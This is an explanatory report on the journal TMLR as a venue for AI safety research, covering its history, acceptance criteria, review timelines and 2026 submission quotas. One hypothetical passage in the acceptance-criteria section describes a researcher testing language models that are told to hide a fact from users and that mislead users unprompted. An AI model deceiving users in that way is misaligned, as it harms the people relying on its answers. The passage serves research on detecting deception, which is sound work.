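# Transactions on Machine Learning Research as a venue for AI safety work

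## What is TMLR, and why was it created?

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a free online journal that opened for submissions in March 2022. Researchers can submit a paper at almost any time of year, and other researchers review it on a public website. An editor accepts the paper if the evidence supports its claims and at least some readers would want to know the findings. The work does not have to be important or novel. Most well-known machine learning research appears at a few large conferences, which have fixed submission deadlines and whose reviewers consider importance and novelty. TMLR's founders kept the short papers and quick decisions of those conferences but dropped the deadlines.

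### How machine learning research is published

A machine learning paper usually appears first as a preprint, a version that its authors post online before peer review, most often on the server arXiv. In peer review, an editor or conference organizer sends the paper to other researchers in the area and uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. Journals run this process in most sciences, but the main venues in machine learning are three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

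Each conference has a fixed calendar. For its 2021 meeting, NeurIPS took full papers until May 28, released reviews to authors on August 3, announced decisions on September 28 and met in December. Authors who missed the May deadline, or whose paper was rejected in September, could wait for the following year or submit to another conference.

Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to a conference, that take early or unfinished work. Many are non-archival. Archival publication produces the version of record and bars authors from publishing the same work at another archival venue. Authors remain free to submit work elsewhere after releasing it as a preprint or a non-archival workshop paper. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* forbid authors to reuse text, figures or results from a paper that another archival, peer-reviewed venue has published, has accepted or is reviewing,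 but allow them to reuse material from preprints and from workshops whose organizers have publicly declared them non-archival.

Like other journals, TMLR uses rolling review, meaning that authors can submit at any time and each paper moves on its own schedule. Other journals often put papers through several rounds of revision, but TMLR allows only one discussion phase. The editors-in-chief run the journal and assign each paper to an action editor, a researcher who recruits at least three reviewers and makes the decision.

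Review at TMLR is double-blind, so authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. TMLR says it chose this because of evidence that single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the paper, can bias the outcome. The journal allows preprints, so a reviewer could still identify the authors by searching for a paper's title. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, like double-blind conferences, the journal asks reviewers not to do this.

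All of this happens on OpenReview, a website where journals and conferences receive submissions and display papers, reviews and decisions. The field already knew the site when TMLR started. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) had announced in *NeurIPS 2021* that the conference was moving its entire reviewing process there. Anyone can read papers still under review in OpenReview's list of *TMLR Submissions*, where placeholders such as "TMLR Paper5199 Authors" replace names.

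### Complaints about the conference system

Researchers had been complaining about conferences for some time before TMLR existed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was then on the NeurIPS advisory board and the ICLR board, made one of the fuller complaints in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*. His group faced a deadline roughly every two months, and students would ask him two months before one what they could finish in time. He thought this produced hurried papers that contained errors or only small advances, and that authors seldom went back to fix them.

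Bengio's other complaint was that rejected papers keep being resubmitted. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR overlap heavily in subject and audience, so researchers whose paper is rejected by one submit it to the next and get new reviewers. Because reviewers' verdicts are noisy, he argued, a paper resubmitted often enough eventually gets in, and each round takes up more of the community's time. Good reviewers are also all in demand during the same few weeks.

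Bengio proposed that authors first submit to a journal with a fast turnaround, and that conference committees then choose papers to present from those the journal had accepted. He argued that preprints already spread results quickly, so conferences could concentrate on selecting the best work, even if it was a year or two old. He suggested using the existing *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). TMLR's founders started a new journal instead, and Bengio served on its advisory board until the start of 2025.

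In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues made a related complaint, that conference incentives push researchers to "beat the state of the art", the best score so far on a standard test. Authors then leave out negative results, the methods that failed or the effects that never appeared, and other groups waste effort rediscovering them. The workshop's remedy was pre-registration, in which reviewers judge an experimental plan before there are any results. Hugo Larochelle, one of TMLR's founders, gave an invited talk there on December 13, 2021, and TMLR still points readers to a presentation about the journal from that workshop.

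TMLR describes itself as a venue "intended to complement JMLR while supporting the unmet needs of a growing ML community". It puts technical correctness ahead of "subjective significance" and offers short review periods with flexible timelines. These features address Bengio's objection to deadlines and the workshop's objection to prizing benchmark scores, although neither Bengio nor the workshop organizers were speaking for TMLR.

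Bengio based his case against conferences on long experience, but he offered no data, and his remarks on stress and haste are one insider's judgment. Others have since made similar charges, including Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who write in *Position* that machine learning conferences have accepted, and sometimes highlighted, studies that were misleading, incorrect or possibly fraudulent. They blame the fallibility of peer review, which TMLR also depends on. Removing the deadline gives authors and reviewers more time to find mistakes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

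### The launch

The first public sign of TMLR came on December 2, 2021, when Bernhard Schölkopf, who was stepping down as co-editor-in-chief of JMLR, mentioned that it would launch soon (Schölkopf (2021), *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*). The founders announced it at NeurIPS that month. It opened for submissions on March 24, 2022 (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022), *TMLR is now accepting submissions*). Its first editors-in-chief were Raia Hadsell of Google DeepMind, Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, and Hugo Larochelle, who is now at the Montreal institute Mila.

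Much of Hadsell and colleagues' announcement is about workload. They had recruited more than 150 action editors and more than 1,500 reviewers, but estimated they could handle only 150 submissions a month because they strictly limited how many papers each person could receive. The action editors look like the bottleneck. At TMLR's current default quota of 12 papers a year each, 150 action editors can handle 150 papers a month, while 1,500 reviewers taking six papers a year each could cover 250, with three reviewers per paper. If submissions exceeded the limit, they said, they would temporarily close the journal to new papers rather than let reviews slow down or ask more of reviewers.

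They also described the first certifications, which are public labels that editors add to some accepted papers, such as those of high quality or those that offer a thorough survey. They hoped for formats beyond the PDF, but TMLR did not introduce a web-based format with interactive figures until November 2025.

TMLR published its first papers in June 2022, according to the ISSN Portal, the international register of periodicals. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) records that by late 2024 submissions had risen from about 100 a month to about 150, the ceiling the founders had named. TMLR ran short of action editors partway through that year and increased their number from 202 to 418. The pool of reviewers shrank slightly over the same period, to 2,026. TMLR published about 908 papers in 2024 and had published more than 1,735 since its launch.

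### TMLR and JMLR

TMLR belongs to a family of publications that began with JMLR. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded JMLR in 2000 so that anyone could read machine learning research online for free. The leading journal at the time, *Machine Learning*, had a commercial publisher and cost institutions $1,050 a year. In 2001 about two-thirds of its editorial board resigned in support of JMLR, which soon became the field's leading journal. According to JMLR's own history, which also covers these events, Geoffrey Hinton suggested the name "Transactions in Machine Learning Research" for something similar in 2006, when the JMLR editors were discussing a series for workshop proceedings. The series took a different name and is now *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR).

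In 2015 JMLR's editors announced a plan to make it an umbrella for several publications. One idea was a journal in the style of *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal that asks reviewers to judge whether research is sound and leaves its importance to readers. TMLR closely resembles that idea, though JMLR's history does not say that TMLR grew out of it. Schölkopf did present TMLR as part of the umbrella strategy, which he expected to help JMLR keep up with the field. Monthly submissions to JMLR had grown from around 30 in 2013 to well above 100 by 2021.

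TMLR advises authors to send it their shorter papers and to send JMLR extended works that incorporate material they have already published. TMLR takes only work that has not appeared in an archival venue, so a researcher who wants to expand a conference paper can try JMLR but not TMLR. TMLR now probably publishes more papers than JMLR. Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR*, put JMLR's output at a little over 250 papers a year. That is under a third of what TMLR published in 2024.

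### Who runs it, what it covers and where it is indexed

The nonprofit Journal of Machine Learning Research Inc. operates TMLR, along with JMLR, PMLR and a journal on data-centric research. TMLR's *Contact Information* describes the journal as self-published and run entirely by volunteers. TMLR is free for authors and readers, and sponsors support it.

All three founders have left as editors-in-chief, Hadsell after 2023, Cho after 2024 and Larochelle at the end of 2025, and now sit on the advisory board. TMLR lists five current editors-in-chief: Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal, Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo, Yoshitomo Matsubara of Yahoo, Naila Murray of Meta and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies peer review.

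TMLR's official scope covers original papers on the computational and mathematical principles behind learning, "be it in brains or in machines". It lists nine kinds of paper, seven of which follow, with small changes, the list that Kaelbling published for JMLR in 2000. Those seven include new algorithms, theory, surveys, studies of how learning systems behave, and methods for assessing performance on new tasks. The two additions are studies that try to reproduce published results, and new approaches to analyzing, visualizing and understanding learning systems.

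Indexing matters because some universities count a publication only if particular databases list the journal. Cho and colleagues recalled hearing this about institutions in South America and Europe. The computer science bibliography dblp added TMLR in 2023, but technical faults kept it from listing papers properly until some time in 2024. Scopus, a large commercial database of research, approved TMLR on January 14, 2025, and the Directory of Open Access Journals approved it the next day. The editors had also applied to Web of Science, Scopus's main rival, and were still waiting for an answer in January 2025.

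### Why this might matter for AI safety research

In this report, a safety paper is one about alignment, interpretability or safety evaluation. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model, such as which computations lead it to a particular answer. Safety evaluation research measures what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave, to judge their risks and reliability.

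TMLR's scope does not mention safety, but safety papers fit it easily. Interpretability closely matches the scope's item on understanding learning systems. Much alignment work consists of experiments on how models behave, and evaluation papers often propose a new task and a way to score it.

TMLR's decision not to judge importance can help safety papers. The journal aims to support discussion of subjects that mainstream venues may not accept yet but that could prove important later. Reviewers who have to rate importance tend to fall back on what the field already values, and a safety paper can do badly by that measure. It may examine a failure that today's models show only in contrived settings, or find that a popular interpretability method stops working on a second model. Neither result improves a benchmark score, but under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers should not reject a paper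 for that reason.

The policy is more useful for sound work on questions that few people yet care about than for work on topics that conference reviewers already find important. Authors lose little by submitting the latter to a conference, where acceptance brings a distinction that ordinary acceptance at TMLR is not meant to carry. TMLR wrote the policy for machine learning as a whole, so it is not evidence that conferences reject safety papers unfairly.

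A safety paper also needs an editor and reviewers who know the area, since an action editor can reject a submission immediately if the journal lacks the expertise to review it. Several of TMLR's action editors list relevant fields. Amrit Singh Bedi of the University of Central Florida lists AI alignment, Serguei Barannikov of the French research agency CNRS lists mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal mechanisms in detail), and A. Feder Cooper of Yale lists evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They are a handful among several hundred action editors, most of whom work on other topics.

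## What must a paper show to be accepted?

TMLR reviewers answer two questions about a submission. The more important one, according to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" The other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper explains them clearly. If both answers are yes, the action editor should accept the paper, even if its contribution is modest.

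The review form follows these questions closely. Under TMLR's guidelines, reviewers answer yes or no to each one and explain why. They then list the changes they want and mark each as critical to their support or merely helpful. They don't score the paper's importance or novelty. They can later recommend a certification for a paper they think is important, but acceptance doesn't depend on it.

### The question about evidence

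Reviewers judge a paper's evidence by comparing its claims with what its experiments or proofs establish, so a paper that claims more needs more evidence. A paper reporting that one model gave inconsistent answers to a set of questions needs little more than the answers and a sound way of scoring them. A paper claiming that a new training method makes models more honest needs experiments that measure honesty and rule out other explanations for the improvement.

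TMLR tells editors not to accept papers that make bold statements without rigorous evidence or incorrectly claim novelty over published work. Authors can study a familiar method without penalty if they don't present it as new.

### Why the criteria avoid "significant", "impactful" and "novel"

TMLR's criteria avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" and use "interest" instead, so that reviewers don't reject sound work for lacking a benchmark record or a new method. A paper meets the interest criterion if it makes clear that some researchers in its area could learn something from it.

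Interest is easier to judge than significance. A reviewer can often tell whether a paper would interest anyone by thinking of a few people who work on the problem. To judge significance, the reviewer has to predict how the field will develop. TMLR considers such predictions more speculative and leaves them to its certification process.

Whether a paper would interest TMLR's readers is a subjective judgment, and TMLR tells reviewers who are unsure to assume that it would. The journal's readers work on many subjects, so one reviewer's lack of interest is weak evidence that others would feel the same. A specialist in image recognition might see little point in a paper on how a small language model represents dates, but would have no good reason to think that interpretability researchers would agree. Without TMLR's instruction, a paper could be rejected because the reviewer didn't know its subject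 well.

The criterion excludes some papers, such as a class report that re-runs published experiments and draws no wider lesson. Editors also have some room for taste in desk rejection, which happens before a paper goes to reviewers. TMLR's guidelines for action editors mention "lack of technical depth" as a possible reason. An action editor who suspects this problem should consult the editors-in-chief. A simple paper could lack technical depth and still support its claims and interest some readers.

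Some people who separate correctness from significance still want to keep significance as a criterion. DMLR, TMLR's sister journal for data-centric research, requires papers to be both sound and significant. The ICLR organizers, in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, call correctness "mostly objective" and significance "entirely subjective". But they also think that a shared taste in problems and solutions defines a research community, which is a reason to let reviewers use that taste.

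### Adding evidence or narrowing the claim

When a paper claims more than its evidence supports, TMLR lets the authors either provide more evidence, usually by running more experiments, or reduce the claim. It expects reviewers to ask for experiments often, and reminds them that reducing the claim is also a solution.

Suppose a researcher builds a test for deception in language models. She instructs a model to hide a fact from a user, then runs a program that flags the replies it classifies as deceptive. She tries this on two models from the same developer, with 250 deceptive and 250 honest replies from each. The program flags 92% of one model's deceptive replies and 88% of the other's, and wrongly flags about 5% of the honest ones. She claims in her abstract that the test detects deception in language models.

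A reviewer agrees that the paper would interest readers, since many researchers would like such a test, but finds the evidence insufficient. The claim is about language models in general, and the researcher has tested only two, both from one developer. The reviewer objects that these two probably have similar training, so the program may be picking up habits that other developers' models lack. Collecting more replies would not help, because the 92% figure, based on 250 deceptive replies, is already accurate to within about three percentage points for that model. The reviewer adds that the researcher told both models to deceive, and that a model might deceive differently without such an instruction.

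If she wants to keep a broad claim, she needs broader evidence. She could run the test on six more models from four other developers and add situations in which models mislead users without being asked to. If the test worked on five of the new models but did no better than chance on the sixth, she could claim that it works on most of the models she tried, but would have to report the failure. That claim is narrower than her original one but much broader than two models could support.

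The easier fix is to claim less. She could rewrite the abstract to say that the test detects instructed deception in two models from one developer, and that she does not know whether it works on others. She would need to make the same change in the title, introduction and conclusion, because a reviewer could fairly object if the broad claim remained in any of them. This takes an afternoon and no computing time. If the rest of the paper is sound, the action editor can accept it on condition that she makes these edits, which TMLR calls "accept with minor revision".

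TMLR's criteria do not favor either repair. The narrower paper is less exciting, but a developer who reads it will know to check the program before relying on it for other models. Careful wording can't fix every problem, however. If the deceptive replies were all longer than the honest ones, the program might only be detecting length, and then even the claim about two models would lack support. The researcher would have to compare replies of similar length or stop claiming that the program detects deception.

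### Clear writing for human readers

TMLR's pages currently have two versions of the acceptance criteria. In the older version, which remains in the editorial policies and the guidelines for reviewers and action editors, TMLR asks reviewers whether "accurate, convincing and clear evidence" supports the claims, and whether at least some readers would be interested in the findings. On the current criteria page, TMLR has dropped "clear" from the question about evidence and added clear communication to the question about interest.

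Under the editorial policies, editors already could not accept papers that weren't clearly written, so the change matters less than it might seem. The current page is more detailed: a paper should make plain what its authors found, why some researchers in the area might care and what readers can learn from it. Reviewers should judge presentation problems by whether they materially impede understanding, so awkward English should not keep an otherwise good paper from being accepted. A paper fails if readers cannot work out the problem setting or the experimental setup. For example, a safety evaluation would probably fail if readers couldn't tell which models the authors tested or how they scored the answers.

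TMLR's criterion on interest and clarity specifies human readers. TMLR now says that a paper generated with little or no human involvement is "unlikely to meet this criterion", at least with current AI systems. This does not ban such papers or imply that they are necessarily incorrect.

TMLR is stricter about the use of language models. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, dated 2024, the journal expects the ideas, claims and results in a submission to come from humans. Authors who use a language model in writing a paper must also disclose it in a footnote on the first page. Under the editorial policies, authors may use language models as general-purpose tools but may not list them as authors, and the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including any plagiarism or invented facts. Cho and colleagues explain that the editors formalized this policy in 2024 after a handful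 of suspicious cases, although they had not confidently confirmed any abuse.

These rules can conflict. If a model proves a theorem and a researcher checks the proof and explains it well, the paper could satisfy both acceptance questions, yet an editor who applied the 2024 guidance literally would reject it because the result did not come from a human. Researchers with such papers would be wise to ask the editors-in-chief before submitting.

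### Do reviewers agree about which papers deserve a place?

TMLR objects to judging significance because it considers such judgments subjective. If they are, two groups of reviewers who take significance into account should often disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS tested how often its reviewers disagree in both 2014 and 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the 2014 program, describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee reviewers, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after annual submissions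 had grown more than fivefold, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) reported in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) gives a fuller analysis.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
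| Disagreement expected by chance | about 36% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but mostly about which papers to reject. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 figure comes from fewer than 50 acceptances per committee, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee might also have accepted anywhere from 38% to 64% of them. The much larger 2021 experiment gave almost the same result, so about half now looks fairly reliable for NeurIPS.

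Cortes and Lawrence also tried to explain the disagreement. They modeled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and *ε* is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Using about 6,000 scores, they estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for personal opinion. After they corrected for generosity, shared quality explained about half of the variation in scores, or 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), and personal opinion explained the other half. When they simulated a conference with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted a little over 60% of the papers the first had accepted, which is within the range they had estimated from the experiment.

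This helps TMLR's case only if the personal half consists largely of opinions about significance. A result from 2014 suggests that it might. Reviewers scored each paper's quality from 1 to 10 and judged whether it could have a major impact. The two committees' average quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, while their impact judgments had a correlation of only 0.27. However, reviewers had just two options when judging impact, which tends to lower a correlation. The quality score also didn't measure correctness alone, because NeurIPS had told reviewers to consider originality and significance as well as soundness and clarity.

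Neither experiment asked reviewers to rate correctness alone, so neither shows whether they would agree about it more. Some of the 2021 evidence suggests that they often wouldn't. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports that when the organizers surveyed chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the cases were borderline papers, but in some others only one committee had found a flaw. Reviewers miss flaws whether or not they also have to judge significance. ICLR's organizers are confident that correctness is mostly objective, but they warn that verifying it can take a huge amount of work.

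TMLR's decisions might be less arbitrary than a conference's because it has no quota and can accept every paper that meets its criteria. A conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions has to choose among many papers of similar merit, and the 2021 analysis suggests that being more selective would make the results more arbitrary. However, if the experiment were repeated at TMLR, a higher rate of agreement than at NeurIPS would not be enough to show that its decisions were less arbitrary. Two committees that each accepted 69% of papers at random would each accept about 69% of the papers the other accepted, well above the NeurIPS figure.

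Cortes and Lawrence do not conclude that venues should stop using subjective judgment. They point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, yet still choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, some variety in their judgments may be better, since it keeps them from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. At TMLR too, if most reviewers believed that only large benchmarks count as convincing evidence, they would consistently reject careful studies of a single model and give correctness as the reason. Cortes and Lawrence propose that conferences score rigor, clarity, originality and significance separately, then agree on how to combine the scores. TMLR also separates rigor from significance, but goes further by leaving significance out of the decision.

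### Does a correctness standard filter too little?

A paper can be correct and still not be worth reading. If a journal publishes everything that is sound, readers have to find the important work themselves, and authors may learn to avoid risk by narrowing their claims. The researcher with the deception test, for example, could report only how many replies her program flagged in one set of conversations. Nobody could dispute that number, but few people would need to know it. The interest criterion is supposed to stop such papers, but TMLR tells reviewers to give authors the benefit of the doubt.

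In practice, TMLR rejects many submissions. Cho and colleagues put the 2024 acceptance rate at 69% of the papers that went through review, or 51% when they included withdrawals and desk rejections. The 2023 figures were 66% and 50%. The 2024 rates imply that TMLR rejected about 23% of submissions after review and that about 26% were withdrawn or desk-rejected.

An independent count over a longer period gave a similar result. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Zachary Robertson (2026) collected the public records of 4,865 submissions that had at least three reviews and a decision. Editors had rejected about 28% of them and accepted the rest.

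ICLR, a large conference, accepts a much smaller share of submissions than TMLR does. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% across all 19,525 valid submissions, including those that authors withdrew or organizers desk-rejected. The comparable figure for TMLR in 2024 is 51%. Among papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 5,355 of 13,763, or 39%, compared with TMLR's 69%. By either measure, a submission to TMLR was nearly twice as likely to be accepted. The two venues receive different papers, so these figures aren't the odds for a particular manuscript.

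Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of how well a venue checks its papers. When review leads an author to narrow an exaggerated claim, as TMLR wants, the paper still counts as an acceptance. A journal could also reject half its submissions and miss serious errors in the rest. The rates do rebut the criticism that TMLR publishes almost anything, but they don't show whether many of its papers are unimportant, and TMLR accepts that some will be.

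Whether this is a weakness depends on how well reviewers at more selective venues can identify important work. Cortes and Lawrence compared the quality scores from 2014 with each paper's citation count seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

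That conclusion favors a venue that tries only to keep out weak work, but the evidence for it is limited. A correlation of 0.22 is weak, and citations are a rough measure of a paper's value. The accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The reviewers' separate judgments of impact did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16, so their opinions about importance had some value but were still a poor basis for rejecting papers. One paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later received more citations than all but two of those it accepted.

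## How does rolling review work, and how long does it take?

TMLR aims to decide on regular papers (up to 12 pages of main text) about nine weeks after submission. In 2024 the median wait was 97 days, or nearly 14 weeks. That was still about a month faster than NeurIPS, and authors could submit at any time. Submissions have since risen sharply, and in 2026 TMLR began limiting how many papers each author can submit.

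### What authors can submit

Authors should first check that their paper doesn't reuse work from an archival venue, because TMLR bans this, including expanded conference papers. A group that has published a paper at ICML can't add five experiments and send the result to TMLR. It could write a separate paper about the new experiments and cite the old one, as long as it didn't repeat the earlier results.

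Authors also can't submit the same paper to TMLR and a conference at the same time. To move it from one to the other, they have to wait for a decision or withdraw it first.

Preprints and non-archival workshop papers are exempt, though authors should check that the workshop has stated in writing that it is non-archival. Under TMLR's guidelines, authors can post a preprint under their own names at any time, even during review, but the submission must not link to a version that names them. A researcher can therefore present early results at a non-archival workshop, finish the paper, and post it as a preprint on the day she submits it to TMLR.

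### From submission to publication

Every author needs an OpenReview profile that lists recent employers and collaborators, which the journal uses to find conflicts of interest. The authors format the paper with TMLR's template, remove their names and upload it. TMLR then emails them to ask which action editors would suit the paper. The editors-in-chief assign an action editor, normally within a week.

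The action editor has a week to check that the paper is suitable for review. TMLR's listed reasons for desk rejection include naming the authors, altering the template and overlapping with published work. If the paper passes, the editor assigns at least three reviewers. To help the editor choose, OpenReview ranks potential reviewers by how closely their publications match the submission. Other researchers can also volunteer, and the editor decides whether to accept them.

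Reviewers have two weeks to read a regular paper and four weeks for a longer one. Authors can see each review as soon as it arrives, but reviewers can't see one another's until all three are in, which keeps their opinions independent.

Once the third review is in, authors and reviewers discuss the paper for two to four weeks. TMLR advises authors to respond within the first two weeks. They can revise the paper as often as they like, and reviewers can comment on each new version. The initial reviews contain no score or overall verdict, because TMLR wants reviewers to keep an open mind while the authors respond. After two weeks, each reviewer sends the action editor one of four recommendations: accept, leaning accept, leaning reject or reject. The editor then has a week to decide, or longer if authors and reviewers are still talking.

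The calendar below shows the latest date for each step if a researcher submits a regular paper on Monday, February 1, 2027.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Editors-in-chief assign an action editor | 1 week | February 8 |
| Action editor checks the paper and assigns reviewers | 1 week | February 15 |
| Three reviewers submit their reviews | 2 weeks | March 1 |
| Authors respond, and reviewers send recommendations | 2 to 4 weeks | March 29 |
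| Action editor decides | 1 week | April 5 |

The steps add up to 63 days, which matches TMLR's target of nine weeks. The guidelines are ambiguous about whether the action editor gets a separate week to find reviewers. If the editor does, the decision would come by April 12, after 70 days. Cho and colleagues estimate that a paper would take 60 to 70 days if everyone met their deadlines. The process would be two weeks shorter if reviewers sent their recommendations as early as possible.

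After acceptance, the authors prepare a final version with their names and a link to the paper's review page. TMLR asks the action editor to check it "quickly" but sets no deadline. TMLR publishes the paper as soon as the editor approves it, because the journal doesn't have to wait for an issue or a conference.

If the editor rejects the paper, the authors can revise it and resubmit it as a new submission, with a link to the old one and a list of changes. Only the action editor sees the link, so the reviewers don't learn who the authors are. Authors who reveal their names on the rejected version cannot resubmit it.

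### How long papers take in practice

The 97-day median for 2024 is the time from submission to decision for regular papers only, and it was six days longer than in 2023. On the sample calendar, a paper that took 97 days would get its decision on May 9, almost five weeks after the official limit. Cho and colleagues put NeurIPS 2024 at 126 days and JMLR at more than 200, though the JMLR figure dates from 2021 and JMLR tends to receive much longer papers. TMLR has since released an annual report for 2025, which authors can check for newer figures.

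In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson used OpenReview's timestamps to measure the last part of the process, from the third review to the decision, for 4,865 papers. TMLR's limit for this stage is 35 days, with four weeks for discussion and one for the decision. The median was 45.2 days, and 82.5% of papers took longer than 35. A quarter took more than 57 days, and one in ten took more than 72.

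Some of these delays may have been within the rules, since editors can wait while a discussion continues. OpenReview doesn't show when reviewers send their recommendations, so Robertson couldn't tell whether a late decision was due to a long discussion, a slow reviewer or a slow editor. But if most papers need the exception, authors can't plan around the 35-day limit. He also left out 571 papers that had three reviews but no decision yet. Many of those were slow, so the true median is probably somewhat higher.

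Robertson's write-up contains two inconsistencies. He dates his data to February 6, 2025, but the post to February 6, 2026. The later date must be right for both, because editors had accepted about 72% of his 4,865 papers, or roughly 3,500, and TMLR had published only about 1,735 by mid-December 2024. He also gives total submissions as 5,844 in one place and 5,784 in another. Neither inconsistency affects the median, which he calculated from the 4,865 papers.

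The audit doesn't include the wait for reviews, where most of the delay seems to occur. Subtracting Robertson's 45 days from the 97-day median for the whole process leaves about 52 days before the third review. The official limits allow 28 days for this stage, or 35 with a separate week for finding reviewers. By this estimate, papers run at least 17 days late before the third review and about 10 days late after it. The estimate is rough because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and because Robertson's data cover more years and include longer papers.

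Robertson found little sign that a long wait means a paper is likely to be rejected, as authors sometimes worry. Editors rejected 26.9% of papers that waited 15 to 35 days after the third review and 30.5% of those that waited 75 to 100 days. Only 330 papers fall into the slower group, so chance could easily explain the gap. He concludes that the extra time is "pure process latency", but his data don't show this. A longer discussion could improve a paper without changing its chance of acceptance, and he didn't compare the papers before and after review.

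### Why reviews arrive late

Cho and colleagues suggest that decisions slowed partly because responsive reviewers were hard to find, a frequent complaint from action editors in 2024. TMLR had invited the first author of every published paper to become a reviewer, but the reviewer pool still shrank slightly.

The reviewer pool looks large enough for that year's submissions. If each of the 2,026 reviewers took the default six papers a year, they could cover about 340 submissions a month with three reviews each, more than twice the 150 or so that TMLR was receiving. In practice, though, an editor needs three people who know the subject, are free that week and will answer. TMLR tries to give each reviewer only one paper at a time, which keeps the workload low enough for a two-week deadline but means that reviewers who are late with one paper are usually unavailable for the next.

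Action editors have a few ways to deal with a missing reviewer. They can invite someone from outside the pool for a single paper, which OpenReview made easier in 2024, or report an unresponsive reviewer to the editors-in-chief. If a reviewer never sends a final recommendation, the action editor can ask permission to decide without it. Action editors also rate every review, and TMLR uses these ratings to remove people from the pool. All of this is work for the action editors, who are volunteers and handle up to 12 papers a year each by default.

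TMLR also stops taking new papers around the end of the year. It closed submissions from December 2, 2024 to January 7, 2025, and from December 2, 2025 to January 6, 2026, about five weeks each time.

### The rise in submissions in 2026

*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), a June post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, reported that TMLR had gone from receiving 500 submissions about every 60 days to receiving 500 in 19 days. That is about 790 a month, more than five times the 2024 figure. Even if a quarter of them left the process before review, as in 2024, about 590 a month would need reviewers, far more than the 340 that the 2024 pool could cover.

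Other venues have the same problem. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions to this shared review system for computational linguistics conferences rose from 10,518 in January to 17,087 in May. The number of reviewers grew by only 23%, and the number of qualified area chairs went from 1,415 to 1,424. The organizers responded by requiring authors to do more reviewing.

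AI tools are partly responsible because they let people produce a plausible paper quickly. ICLR's organizers point out that much of the field's growth came before these tools were good enough to matter. They add that a field with many more newcomers than experts will run short of reviewers anyway. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the program committee. For 2027, the conference has limited each author to 20 papers, and only one of those papers can have no qualified reviewer among its authors.

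Jessica describes a "review death spiral" that could make the shortage worse. Overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, so a careless paper has a better chance of being accepted by luck. That encourages people to submit more careless papers, which overload the reviewers further. TMLR is vulnerable to this because authors can submit at any time for free.

### Limits on how many papers an author can submit

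TMLR announced annual submission quotas for authors on June 17, 2026. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and each submission uses some of it. A paper with more authors uses less of each author's budget. Every author must have enough budget left for the paper to be submitted, and desk-rejected papers also count against the budget. Reviewers and action editors get double the budget.

The rule comes from Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, argues that a simple limit is unfair to people who work in large teams, because it charges them as much for a joint paper as for one they wrote alone. Dividing the cost equally among the authors would have the opposite fault, since people could add names to their papers and submit many more. His formula allows a compromise. With TMLR's settings, a paper with *a* authors costs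 each of them

*f*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/*a*ᵖ)

The organizers choose *p* indirectly, by deciding how many papers a person could submit alone and how many as part of a large team. If *p* were 0, a paper's count toward the submission limit would be split equally among its authors. A higher *p* makes joint papers count for more. TMLR allows two solo papers or nine papers with nine authors each, which makes *p* about 0.54 and gives the following limits.

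| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for a reviewer or action editor |
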